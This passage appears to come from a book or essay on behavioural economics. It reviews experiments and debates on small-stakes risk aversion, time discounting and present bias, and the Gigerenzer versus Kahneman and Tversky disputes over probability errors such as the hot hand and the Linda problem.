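The same question applies to Rabin's premise that a person would refuse the small bet at many levels of wealth. Many people with different amounts of money refuse it, but an experimenter who sees each of them once has not seen any one person refuse at many levels of wealth. Making someone $100,000 richer to find out is impractical.

Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, asked 41 German students to choose between a certain sum and an even chance of slightly more or slightly less. The certain sums ranged from €3,000 to €110,000, and the possible gain was 10 per cent larger than the possible loss. An arrangement with a casino gave the students a small chance of playing for the real amounts. A majority chose the certain sum at all six levels. In two further groups, of 30 and 40 Indian students,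 the certain sums went up to 6,000 and 5,000 rupees, when 50 rupees was about a day's pay. Most of these students also chose the certain sum, although the possible gain was 50 per cent larger than the loss in one group and 80 per cent larger in the other.

A person who chose this way throughout would contradict expected utility over wealth. The results are also hard to explain by loss aversion unless the students treated the certain sum as already theirs, since none of the amounts was a loss. Underweighting the chance of winning would explain the German choices, but the Indian group with the most generous odds would have had to treat an even chance as no more than about 36 per cent, which is lower than the usual estimate.

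Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, doubted that students regarded the casino sums as real money. They offered smaller amounts to 590 undergraduates at Georgia State University, using a design that Cox and Sadiraj had proposed. Each student made 28 choices between a certain sum, which the experimenters called "lab wealth", and a gamble around it with a slightly higher average. A student might choose between $15 and an even chance of $7 or $25 at the low end, and between $135 and an even chance of $127 or $145 at the high end. The possible loss was $8 and the possible gain $10 in both cases. The computer mixed these choices with 72 others in random order, and each student played one choice for real.

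Students chose the certain sum less often as it grew. Harrison and colleagues estimated that the probability of choosing it fell from 0.68 at $15 to 0.33 at $135, passing one half at around $60. They concluded that Rabin's puzzle has no empirical basis for the kind of people who usually take part in experiments, but added that other populations might behave differently.

This refutes the premise that Rabin's theorem needs, at least as a generalisation about these students. It gives much less support to expected utility over total wealth, the theory that the theorem attacked. Under that theory, a student with total wealth of $5,000, a low figure for someone with a career ahead of them, would have to be cautious when worth $5,015 and bold when worth $5,135, only 2 per cent more. Another student, worth $5,120 on arrival, would have to be cautious at $5,135, where the first had become bold. It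 is much more plausible that both students looked at the sums on the screen and ignored the rest of what they owned. Cox and Sadiraj's utility of income allows this, and so does Wakker's moving reference point.

An experimenter can separate the two ways of looking at the same money by holding the final amounts fixed and changing only the description. In one experiment, 88 per cent of 77 students at Wakker's university in Rotterdam refused a bet to lose €10 or gain €11. Later the students faced the same final amounts in two forms. When they received an extra €10 and then chose whether to take the same bet, 78 per cent refused. When they chose between €10 for certain and a gamble that paid €21 or nothing, 62 per cent refused the gamble. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but expected utility over final wealth does not allow any difference.

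The experimenters had also measured how each student weighted probabilities, and they adjusted the odds of both gambles to cancel this out, which left the odds near one half. When they instead raised the chance of winning the basic bet to the level required by a theory of probability weighting without reference points, 63 per cent on average, 74 per cent of students still refused it. These results favour loss aversion as an explanation of Rabin's bet, but they don't show that it is the whole explanation, because a small majority preferred the €10 even when nobody could lose anything.

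### A coin that may not be fair

Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, offers a way to keep both expected utility and total wealth. Rabin's theorem assumes that the person believes the stated odds. In subjective expected utility theory, people act on their own probabilities, which an observer can infer only from their choices. Someone who thinks they have a 47 per cent chance of winning will refuse to risk $100 to win $110 at any level of wealth, even if every dollar is worth the same to them. But they would risk $1,000 to win $1,200.

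Whitmeyer proves that once beliefs are free in this way, refusing one bet implies very little about which others a person must refuse. A person who refuses to risk $100 for $110 must refuse any other bet that depends on the same event, risks at least $100 and offers no better ratio of gain to loss. So they must refuse to risk $1,000 for $1,100 on that event, but they may accept the same risk for $1,101, and the absurd refusals no longer follow.

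Whitmeyer asks why the probabilities that guide someone's choice should be the ones the experimenter gives them. The obvious objection is that experimenters state the odds and toss the coin in front of people. The question is still reasonable if the person refuses to bet on heads but would bet on tails. But many people who refuse Rabin's bet would surely refuse it whichever side of the coin paid out. If dollars have constant value, no single belief about the coin explains both refusals, because heads and tails cannot both have a 47 per cent chance. If the value of each extra dollar falls as wealth rises, adding the inequalities for the two refusals gives heads and tails equal weight. Rabin's argument then applies again, and the person must refuse at least one version of the absurdly attractive large bet. Whitmeyer's result therefore reconciles expected utility with the refusal of a single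 bet on a single event, but not with a general dislike of such bets.

### Averages over people and averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters criticised the benchmark on different grounds in 2019. In one example, a bet raises a person's wealth by 50 per cent if a coin lands heads and cuts it by 40 per cent if it lands tails. Wealth grows by 5 per cent a round on average, but only because a few lucky players become extremely rich. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a person who keeps playing will almost certainly lose nearly all their wealth in the long run. Physicists call a process ergodic if the average over many copies equals the average over time for one of them, and this process is not ergodic. Peters argued that economists take the wrong average and then use utility functions to correct the error, and that people should instead make their wealth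 grow as fast as possible over time.

Wakker, Jason Doctor and Tong Wang defended the economists' approach in a 2020 reply. Expected utility theory does not require people to accept Peters's bet. A person whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth refuses it, and for bets that multiply wealth, maximising the long-run growth rate amounts to maximising the expected value of that logarithm. The theory's axioms concern one person's preferences among gambles, and the probability-weighted average follows from them, so the theory does not rest on imagining many copies of a person.

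Peters's proposal does not justify refusing Rabin's bet either. Someone with logarithmic utility and wealth of w dollars accepts a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11 if (w + 11)(w − 10) is greater than w², which holds whenever w is more than $110. If bets add fixed sums to wealth instead of multiplying it, wealth grows fastest when people take every bet with a positive average gain, and this bet's average gain is 50 cents. In both cases, nearly everyone who refuses the bet is making a mistake.

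## Do choices between sooner and later money test discounting?

Experimenters who study patience have usually assumed that subjects treat each dated payment in isolation, much as the Georgia students seemed to treat each gamble. They offer $100 today or $110 next week and use the choice to measure how heavily a person discounts the future, which assumes that people get the enjoyment from each payment on the day it arrives. Standard theory doesn't make that assumption. In this case the critics persuaded some of the experimenters, who then designed new experiments.

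### What a constant rate implies

Exponential discounting gives a person one yearly discount rate, ρ, and applies it to every delay. A payment of X dollars in t years is worth X·e^(−ρt) now, which is the δᵗ formula written with continuous compounding. If someone is indifferent between $15 now and X dollars in t years, then

ρ = ln(X / 15) / t,

and the result should be the same for every t. Someone who needs $20 to wait one month should need a third more for each further month. That comes to about $474 for a one-year wait and about $15 quadrillion for a ten-year wait.

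In 1981 Thaler asked people what later payments they would value the same as $15 at once. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, convert these into yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. A person who discounted exponentially and wanted $100 after ten years would have asked for only $15.24 after one month. Other accounts of the study give different figures because Thaler used more than one set of delays. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, quotes median answers of $30 for three months, $60 for one year and $100 for three years, which imply rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent.

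Many economists took the falling rates as evidence of present bias, an extra preference for whatever is available right now. In the usual model, a payoff today has a weight of 1 and a payoff t periods away a weight of βδᵗ, where β is less than 1. Suppose β is 0.9 and δ is so close to 1 that a week makes no difference. Then $110 next week is worth $99 today, and the person takes $100 now. If both payments are a year further off, β shrinks them equally, and the person prefers to wait the extra week for $110. When the year is up, they will predictably switch to the $100, whereas an exponential discounter would change plans only if something unexpected happened.

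The answers Thaler collected are weak evidence that people break their plans, because he questioned them only once. The economist Yoram Halevy points out that preferring the sooner payment when it is immediate and the later one when both are distant is not in itself inconsistent. To find out whether people change their minds, an experimenter has to ask them again when the date arrives. *Four Days Later in Cincinnati* reports two tests in which people chose several weeks ahead between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one, then chose again just before the sooner payment was due. Those who changed their minds were as likely to become more patient as less patient.

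The falling rates may also depend on the length of the wait rather than on how close it is to the present. In an experiment described by Frederick and colleagues, Daniel Read asked people about a 24-month wait and about the three eight-month waits that make it up. The yearly rates for the three shorter waits were about the same, so people were no more impatient about the near future than the distant future. But they discounted more in total over the three shorter waits than over the single long one, which is inconsistent with any discount function, exponential or present-biased.

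### Being paid is not the same as consuming

The theory of discounting is about when people consume. The economist Victor Fuchs, among others, argued in the early 1980s that anyone who can borrow and save has no reason to let the date of a payment determine when they spend.

Suppose Ana and Ben can both borrow and save at 5 per cent a year, and an experimenter offers each of them $100 today or $110 in a year. Ana wants to spend everything today, but she should still choose the $110, because she can borrow $104.76 now and use the $110 to repay the loan with interest. Ben, who would rather spend the money next year, should choose the $110 too. If the later payment were only $103, both should take the $100. Ana would spend it, and Ben would put it in the bank and have $105 next year. Since both should choose according to the interest rate, however patient they are, their choices don't measure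 their patience.

Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. If Ana and Ben could borrow at 20 per cent and save at 2 per cent, they should both wait for the later money if the return is above 20 per cent and take the sooner money if it is below 2 per cent. In 1999 Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams proposed that choices about returns between the two rates do reveal patience. Robin Cubitt and Daniel Read showed in 2007 that even these choices need not reveal patience. Someone might prefer spending an extra $20 next month to spending an extra $15 today, but still choose to receive $15 today because they can spread the spending over both months.

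Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, review these problems and conclude that choices between dated payments depend partly on factors other than time preference. They calculate that a 20-year-old who planned their spending over a lifetime would spend about a penny more a day after a $100 windfall. Nearly 90 per cent of the 222 empirical papers they surveyed assumed that people consume a reward when they receive it.

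The assumption that people spend payments on receipt often fails. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Ernesto Reuben, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales in which some participants took a cheque at once instead of waiting two weeks for a larger one. More than half of those participants then took more than two weeks to cash it. Some evidence does support the assumption. Steffen Andersen and coauthors found that their model fitted Danish adults' choices best when they assumed that people spent each payment on receipt, though they had also assumed that people immediately spend what they win in gambles.

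The objection does little to defend the standard model. If Thaler's subjects had been choosing by market interest rates, they would not have asked for 120 per cent a year. Frederick and colleagues note that being unable to borrow doesn't explain why someone with several thousand dollars in an account paying 4 per cent would take $100 today over $150 in a year. When Coller and Williams explained the borrowing-and-saving argument to some of their subjects and told them the interest rates available outside the laboratory, the subjects' choices changed only slightly. The subjects did not behave like Ana and Ben, but their answers still don't show how they discount enjoyment.

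Other answers suggest that people may not be applying a discount rate at all. Frederick's team describes a study in which Rubinstein asked students to choose between four payments of $997, starting on 1 March, and four of $1,000, each a month later than the corresponding $997. Only 34 per cent chose the earlier payments. When he asked only about the last pair, $997 on 1 November or $1,000 on 1 December, 54 per cent chose the earlier one. Someone who takes the $997 in that last pair, and whose discount rate is constant or falls with delay, should also prefer the $997 in each of the nearer pairs, and so choose the four earlier payments. Cohen and colleagues list confusion as one possible reason people seem to discount so heavily.

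### Can the later payment be trusted?

A person may also take the money now because they are not sure of getting it later. Thaler saw this problem in 1981, when he considered using real money and asked, "Would subjects believe they would get paid in five years?" Uri Benzion and coauthors later asked subjects to imagine arriving to collect their earnings, learning that a "financially solid" institute was temporarily short of funds, and stating how much they would need to receive later. The subjects had also experienced three-digit inflation.

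Doubts of this kind can look like present bias. Suppose someone does not discount the future at all, but thinks there is a one-in-four chance that an experimenter who doesn't pay today will never pay. They will want $20 later in place of $15 today, whether the delay is a month or a year. The implied yearly discount rate is 345 per cent for the month and 29 per cent for the year. A risk that grew steadily with time would not have this effect, because it would add a constant amount to the discount rate.

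Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma tested the role of certainty in 1995. When they offered people a choice between 100 Dutch florins now and 110 in a month, 82 per cent took the 100. When they offered another group a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 100 florins now and a 50 per cent chance of 110 in a month, 39 per cent chose the immediate option. Under the independence axiom, halving both chances should make no difference. Many of those who took the 100 florins may have been attracted to certainty, as people are in the Allais problem.

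Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, set the probability of each payment. Their subjects favoured the sooner payment when it was certain and the later one had an 80 per cent chance of arriving. They chose more patiently when the sooner payment had a 50 per cent chance and the later one 40 per cent, although the later payment was again four-fifths as likely. Discounted expected utility fitted the choices well when both payments were risky but failed when one was certain.

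### From money to work

To measure patience with fewer of these problems, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, replaced the all-or-nothing choice with a budget that subjects could divide between two dates at various interest rates. They could then estimate from the same decisions how much less each extra dollar was worth than the last and how much people discounted delay. Everyone received at least $5 on each date, so nobody could avoid a trip or cashing a cheque by putting all the money on one date. Their estimates of yearly discount rates were much lower than usual, and they found no present bias on average, which they called surprising. Two other teams that took similar care over reliability and transaction costs also found almost no present bias. However, *How Soon Is Now?* reports evidence of present bias from experiments with the same kind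 of budget.

A better budget does not stop subjects from borrowing and saving outside the experiment, and Andreoni and Sprenger later acknowledged that this could make choices look free of present bias. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger 2013) instead used tedious work, which subjects could not put in a bank. The researchers recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week study and promised them $100 in the last week if they completed everything. The tasks were transcribing blurry strings of Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, and each took a little under a minute.

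In week 1, subjects divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. Each task done in week 2 removed between half a task and one and a half tasks from week 3, depending on the rate. In week 2, when the week 2 work was due that day, they made the same decisions again. The computer then picked one of their 20 decisions at random, and they had to carry it out. Everybody also had to do ten tasks of each kind every week, so that they knew what the work was like and couldn't avoid logging in.

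The analysis covers the 80 subjects who finished the study and varied their choices when the exchange rate changed. In week 1 they assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2, but when week 2 came they assigned 24.1. The estimate of β was 0.89, so work on any later day counted for 11 per cent less than the same work today. In the laboratory, most of these subjects also divided money between dates, with immediate payment in cash. For money, the estimate of β was 0.97, or 0.99 when the analysis used only three-week delays. In the version published in 2015, the main estimates were 0.90 for work and 0.97 for money.

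The same people were therefore more present-biased about work than about money. An individual's β for money was almost uncorrelated with their β for work (−0.05), so money choices would have been a poor guide to who would put off work. People put everything on one date in 86 per cent of their money decisions, but in only 31 per cent of their work decisions. Someone who sees payments as interchangeable will choose whichever date offers the better return, as Ana and Ben do. But the money choices implied discount rates of 40 to 140 per cent a year, far above what a bank pays.

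Someone who puts off work may be present-biased or may have had an unexpectedly busy day. People who expect present bias have a reason to commit to a plan, whereas people who expect only surprises want to stay flexible. Augenblick and colleagues therefore let subjects decide in week 4 whether the computer would probably use the plan they made in advance or the choice they made on the day. When commitment was free, 47 of the 80 favoured their earlier plan. In week 2 these people had cut the work due that day by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the others. But demand for commitment was weak, since 91 per cent preferred flexibility if it came with an extra 25 cents.

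The new design also has weaknesses. Subjects could make up for extra tasks by doing less of something else that day, and students who join a seven-week study for a payment at the end may be unusually patient. A bias of 11 per cent is also much smaller than Thaler's figures might suggest. Still, people show present bias in other things they consume immediately. Cohen and colleagues describe a study in which people chose unhealthy snacks 51 per cent of the time for the following week, and 83 per cent of the time for immediate eating. In another, thirsty volunteers chose between a smaller squirt of juice and a larger one five minutes later. About 40 per cent took the smaller one when it was available at once, but only about 20 per cent did when both were delayed by a further 20 minutes. The best experimental evidence for present bias now comes from work, food and drink rather than from the money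 questions that first suggested it.

There is support outside the laboratory too. The field experiment in *Self-Control at Work* (2015) let workers choose dominated contracts, which could cost them pay and never earn them more. Workers whose output depended most on the time left until payday were more likely to choose these contracts, and their output rose more under them. Choosing such a contract makes sense for someone who expects to slack off and wants a penalty for it.

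Cohen and colleagues judge that choices between sooner and later money are not well suited to studying time preferences if utility comes from consumption, and that economists have not agreed on a replacement. These choices do predict some behaviour. In a Swedish study of about 12,000 people, the 13 per cent who had said at age 13 that they would rather have $130 at once than $1,300 in five years later did worse in education and earnings. But measures of time preference usually explain less than 5 per cent of the variation in such behaviour, and people may also give patient answers because they trust the experimenter or understand finance better.

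Present bias may not be the only reason people put off work. Matthew Gibson and his coauthors tested how people in a work experiment responded to information about their own past choices. The responses ruled out present bias as the sole cause of changed plans and were consistent with optimism. Optimism would also explain why few people pay for commitment, since optimists see no need for it.

Reddinger (2025), by contrast, suggests that earlier work experiments may have understated present bias. In the Berkeley study, each decision made in week 2 had only a 9 per cent chance of being carried out, so choosing less work for today did not guarantee less work. Reddinger asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days before the work began and again just before it, and found far greater present bias when the consequences of a choice were certain as well as immediate.

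## Are errors in probability and framing right answers to other questions?

Someone who takes $100 today over $110 next week may doubt that the experimenter will pay later, even though the question was meant to measure patience. Gigerenzer thinks much of the evidence for faulty reasoning about probability has a similar problem. He traces the "bias bias", researchers' tendency to see biases where there are none, to treating small samples as if they were large, mistaking random error for systematic error, and assuming that logically equivalent descriptions give a listener the same information.

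A volunteer who gets a probability question wrong may have correctly answered a different question. This defence should identify the other question, show that the answer is right for it, and give some reason to think the volunteer had that question in mind. It meets these conditions in only some of the famous cases.

### Heads, tails, boys and girls

Three tosses of a fair coin are as likely to give HHH as HHT, with a chance of one in eight for each, yet most people think HHT is more likely. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, explained such intuitions by representativeness. They argued that people judge how likely a result is by how closely it resembles the process behind it, and a run without tails does not look typical of a fair coin.

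Gigerenzer, drawing on work by Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren, replies that people seldom watch exactly three tosses. Suppose John tosses a coin four times, which can produce 16 equally likely sequences. HHT appears in four of them (HHTH, HHTT, HHHT and THHT), and HHH in only three (HHHH, HHHT and THHH). Each string appears four times in total, but HHH appears twice in HHHH. So HHT is the right answer to the question of which string John is more likely to see. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing HHHH at least once is about 50 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for HHHT.

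Gigerenzer says the intuition is correct when k < n < ∞, where k is the length of the string and n is the number of tosses a person sees. Nobody sees infinitely many tosses, so the intuition is a mistake only when n equals k. He accepts that the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after three heads, is such a mistake.

Kahneman and Tversky originally asked 92 students, probably aged 15 to 18, about a survey of all the families with six children in a city. In 72 families, the exact order of births was GBGBBG, and the students had to estimate how many families had the order BGBBBB. The two orders are about equally likely, so a good estimate is about 72, but 75 of the students thought the second order was less common, and the median estimate was 30. Every family in the survey had exactly six children, so n equals k, and by Gigerenzer's own condition those students were wrong.

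The students' answers would still be wrong if they had imagined a long line of births instead. The average wait for a string depends on whether its end can double as the start of another copy. For a fair coin, the wait is the sum of 2ʲ over every length j at which the string's first j letters match its last j. HHT matches itself only at full length, so the wait is 8 tosses. HHH matches at lengths 1, 2 and 3, so the wait is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. GBGBBG and BGBBBB each match at lengths 1 and 6, so both have an average wait of 66 births and are equally likely to turn up in a line of any length. The same students judged BBBGGG less likely than GBBGBG, although its average wait is slightly shorter, at 64 births instead of 66. The argument does hold for perfectly regular strings, since HTHTHT takes 84 tosses on average and the irregular HTTHTH takes 66 (Gigerenzer gives 64).

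Another problem in the 1972 article supports the critics better. Kahneman and Tversky described a game in which 20 marbles are distributed at random among five children, and asked whether there would be more "results of type I", where the children get 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, or of type II, where each gets 4. Of 52 students, 36 chose type I. The even split is 1.25 times as likely as that exact uneven split. But there are 20 ways for one child to get five marbles, another three and the rest four, and together they are 16 times as likely as the even split. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that the students seemed to be comparing the two classes of result, even and uneven, and the word "type" arguably suggests that comparison.

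No such reading explains the students' neglect of sample size. Different groups estimated the percentage of days on which the share of boys among newborns would fall in various ranges. One group assumed 10 births a day, another 100 and another 1,000. Their answers were practically identical, although with ten births a day more than 60 per cent are boys on about one day in six, and with 1,000 this practically never happens.

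### The hot hand

Basketball players and fans believe that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky called this "hot hand" an illusion. Their best evidence came from 26 Cornell players who each took 100 undefended shots. By Gigerenzer's account, the researchers reasoned that without a hot hand, hits and misses should be equally common after three hits in a row, and found this for all but one player. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky still cited the result as proof that people see patterns that are not in the data.

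Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later found a mistake in the benchmark, which shows up even in three tosses of a fair coin.

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| TTT | 0 | – | – |

Six of the eight possible sequences of three coin tosses contain a toss that follows a head. If we calculate the share of those tosses that are heads in each sequence, the average of the six shares is 2½ ÷ 6, or 5/12. Yet across all the sequences, four of the eight tosses that follow a head are heads, as expected with a fair coin. The average is lower because every sequence gets the same weight, so the two heads that follow heads in HHH count no more than the single tail that follows a head in HTT. A researcher makes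 the same mistake by calculating each player's share of hits after three hits in a row and comparing it with one half. The shortfall is smaller over 100 shots but does not disappear, because a player who hits half their shots takes only about a dozen of them straight after three hits.

Players who hit as often as they missed after a streak were therefore doing better than chance. Gigerenzer reports that when Miller and Sanjurjo reanalysed the Cornell data, a substantial number of players showed signs of a hot hand. Across all the players, the hot hand raised the chance of a hit by 11 percentage points, roughly the gap between the NBA's average and best three-point shooters.

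The critics are right here. The players answered the researchers' own question better than the researchers did, so there is no need to defend their answer as a right answer to some other question. The reanalysis does not establish that fans judge the size of the effect correctly, or can tell when a player has it. It also does not count against the laws of probability as a standard, since Miller and Sanjurjo found the researchers' mistake by applying those laws more carefully.

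### Random error that looks like bias

In a study published in 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and coauthors asked 39 students to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. On average, the students overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism and underestimated deaths from common ones such as stroke. Paul Slovic and others suggested that publicity makes rare hazards easier to remember, and writers have since cited the pattern as a reason not to trust the public's view of risk.

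Gigerenzer attributes people's apparent tendency to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones to regression toward the mean. In the 1880s Francis Galton found that the sons of tall fathers were shorter than their fathers on average, and that the fathers of tall sons were shorter than their sons. Ralph Hertwig and coauthors checked for the same effect in 2005, when they repeated the original study of these estimates with 45 people. When they started from the true figures, as is usual, they found the original pattern. When they started from the guesses instead, people seemed to underestimate rare causes, with guesses of 10 to 100 deaths matching true figures of about 50 to 500.

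An invented example shows how this can happen. One disease kills 100 people a year and another kills 10,000. For each disease, half the students guess ten times too low and half guess ten times too high, so the guesses are 10 and 1,000 for the first disease and 1,000 and 100,000 for the second. If we sort the answers by guess, the lowest guess is too low and the highest is too high. Students therefore seem to underestimate rare diseases and overestimate common ones, though their errors are random.

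But the example also counts against Gigerenzer's conclusion that the original pattern is only noise. The geometric mean of the guesses, the kind of average Lichtenstein's team used, is exactly 100 for the first disease and 10,000 for the second, so scatter around the truth leaves the usual plot straight. The plot bends only if students' guesses lean towards the middle, and that lean is a bias as Gigerenzer defines it, a systematic gap between the average judgement and the true value. It may still have been a sensible use of what little the students knew. Someone who knows little about botulism does well to guess something closer to the toll of a typical cause of death, just as statisticians pull unreliable estimates towards an average.

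The argument from noise works better for overconfidence. In the usual study, people answer general knowledge questions and state how sure they are. Of the answers they call 90 per cent certain, perhaps 75 or 80 per cent are right. Because this comparison groups answers by stated confidence, which is noisy, random error alone can produce the gap. According to Gigerenzer, reanalyses that also started from accuracy and compared stated confidence found that regression to the mean accounted for most or all of the gap.

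Kahneman and Tversky objected that people use these numbers to communicate. If a surgeon is right only 75 per cent of the time when claiming to be 99 per cent sure, the patient has a reason to complain, whether the cause is noise or vanity. The two sides also disagreed about why average confidence is about ten percentage points higher than accuracy in typical studies. Gigerenzer blames experimenters for choosing trick questions, such as whether New York or Rome is further south (New York is). He cites an analysis of 130 studies in which the gap practically vanished when the questions were a representative sample. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the gap had persisted in studies that drew slightly harder questions at random.

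### Linda

The best-known dispute concerns an imaginary woman named Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

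In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), Gigerenzer argued that these students' answers came from a sound understanding of English, not a misunderstanding of probability. The dictionary meanings of "probable" include "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth", and Linda's story is more coherent if she is a feminist bank teller than if she is simply a bank teller. When researchers asked people to paraphrase the options, 20 to 50 per cent seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was not a feminist. A further 10 to 20 per cent seemed to read the longer option as "if Linda is a bank teller, then she is active in the feminist movement".

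Tversky and Kahneman had tested several such readings. When students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, so that neither had to exclude the other, 82 per cent still rated the longer one higher. When the short statement spelled out that Linda might or might not be an active feminist, 57 per cent still favoured the longer one. When students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent chose the longer one. The lower figures suggest that the wording explains some of the original 85 per cent.

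Doctors made the same error. Tversky and Kahneman asked internists to rank symptoms by the probability that a particular patient would have them. When the list included both an unlikely symptom and that symptom combined with a likely one, on average 91 per cent of rankings put the combination higher. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, for example, this meant ranking partial paralysis with shortness of breath above partial paralysis. When asked how they had read the question, 60 of 62 doctors said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one.

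Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test that avoided the words "probable" and "and". They offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with an extra G in front, so it can never come up unless the first does too. It has about one chance in twelve of winning, compared with one in eight for the shorter sequence. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer one, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. Gigerenzer trusts such intuitions about fair coins when a person sees more tosses than the string contains. The 20 rolls met that condition, but most students still picked the worse bet. It is hard to think of another question that their choice answers correctly.

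Tversky and Kahneman also offered a test for whether an error is a fallacy. After an explanation, the people who made it should be willing to agree that it was a real mistake of thinking and that they should have known better. A student who had only misunderstood the question would protest instead. When the experimenters discussed the answers with a group of 24 doctors, none defended them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Some students were less contrite, and one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

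### An experiment that both sides designed

The error becomes much rarer when experimenters ask "how many?" instead of "how probable?". In Tversky and Kahneman's own study, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65 per cent of them. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent made the error, and reversing the order of the questions reduced this to 11 per cent.

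Kahneman and Tversky thought that counting people makes it obvious that one group is part of the other. They predicted that the error would return if nobody saw both descriptions, and tested this in 1996 by telling students about 1,000 women like Linda. The typical estimate was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers, and more than 50 for "bank tellers and active feminists" from a separate group. Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was ambiguous, since "we invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both. When he repeated the test in Munich, 30 per cent of the students who saw the "and" phrase asked which meaning he intended. Their average estimate was 337 out of 1,000. A third group's average estimate for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" was 125, close to the 132 for bank tellers alone.

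In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), Hertwig and Kahneman ran a joint test instead of exchanging more replies. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. Both men expected the wording "who are" to remove the conjunction effect, but they disagreed about "bank tellers and are feminists", which Hertwig thought unambiguous. Each then designed another experiment. Hertwig removed the unrelated item that had accompanied each question. Kahneman added five unrelated items and had students rank all the categories first. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people online and no unrelated items. The table gives the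 average estimates.

| Description | First experiment | Hertwig's | Kahneman's | 2021 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – | – |

In the first experiment, people gave higher estimates for all three combined descriptions than for bank tellers alone, even with the "who are" phrase, which both men had expected not to raise estimates. In Hertwig's experiment, only the "and" phrase raised them. In Kahneman's, both of the phrases he tested did. Each man got the result he expected from the experiment he designed, and Mellers and colleagues wrote that the two still disagreed. The 2021 repeat resembled Hertwig's design, but its result supported Kahneman, because "and are" raised estimates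 as much as "and" did.

The conjunction effect is less general than the fame of the Linda problem suggests. The joint experiments also used James, a bohemian dropout whom students thought likely to be an artist and unlikely to be a Republican. His story produced no effect in the first experiment, an effect only for "and" in Hertwig's experiment, and an effect for both phrases in Kahneman's. Chandrashekar and colleagues found no effect.

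These experiments also can't show that any one person was inconsistent, because nobody judged both descriptions. Gigerenzer dismisses such comparisons because he regards inconsistency as the whole point of the fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a drug trial can show that one drug works better although no patient takes both. That is a good defence of claims about what causes the estimates. If one group of students guesses on average that 40 women in 100 are feminist bank tellers, and a similar group guesses that 25 are bank tellers, no student has given contradictory answers, but at least one average must be far from the truth.

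### Narrow norms

The joint experiment followed a much angrier exchange. Gigerenzer (1991) had argued that most so-called cognitive illusions do not violate probability theory. In their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky themselves complained of a straw man. They said he had written as if they believed that people use the same rules of thumb however a problem is worded, when they had reported that wording matters. He had also objected to their assigning probabilities to single events, although by their count only two of the twelve biases in their best-known article, from 1974, involved such probabilities. Gigerenzer counted five out of thirteen.

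The argument about single events was partly philosophical. Frequentist statisticians define probability as how often something happens in the long run, so for them it makes no sense to speak of the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller. Gigerenzer did not insist that everyone share this view, but he thought it wrong to count people's answers as errors under a rule that some experts would not apply. Kahneman and Tversky called his position "normative agnosticism" and said it would excuse someone who gave a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its not happening. They added that most people would agree that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year.

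Gigerenzer replied that a sensible person might say a patient already close to death is more likely to die within a week than within a year, taking the question to compare next week with the rest of the year. The example is good, but it supports less than he wanted. Those two periods do not overlap, so the ordinary rules of probability allow death to be more likely in the first. Reading people's answers charitably can clear them of breaking the rule, but it does not show that the rule has exceptions. The frequentist argument also does not apply to the students who chose the worse of two bets on a die, since a die can be rolled repeatedly.

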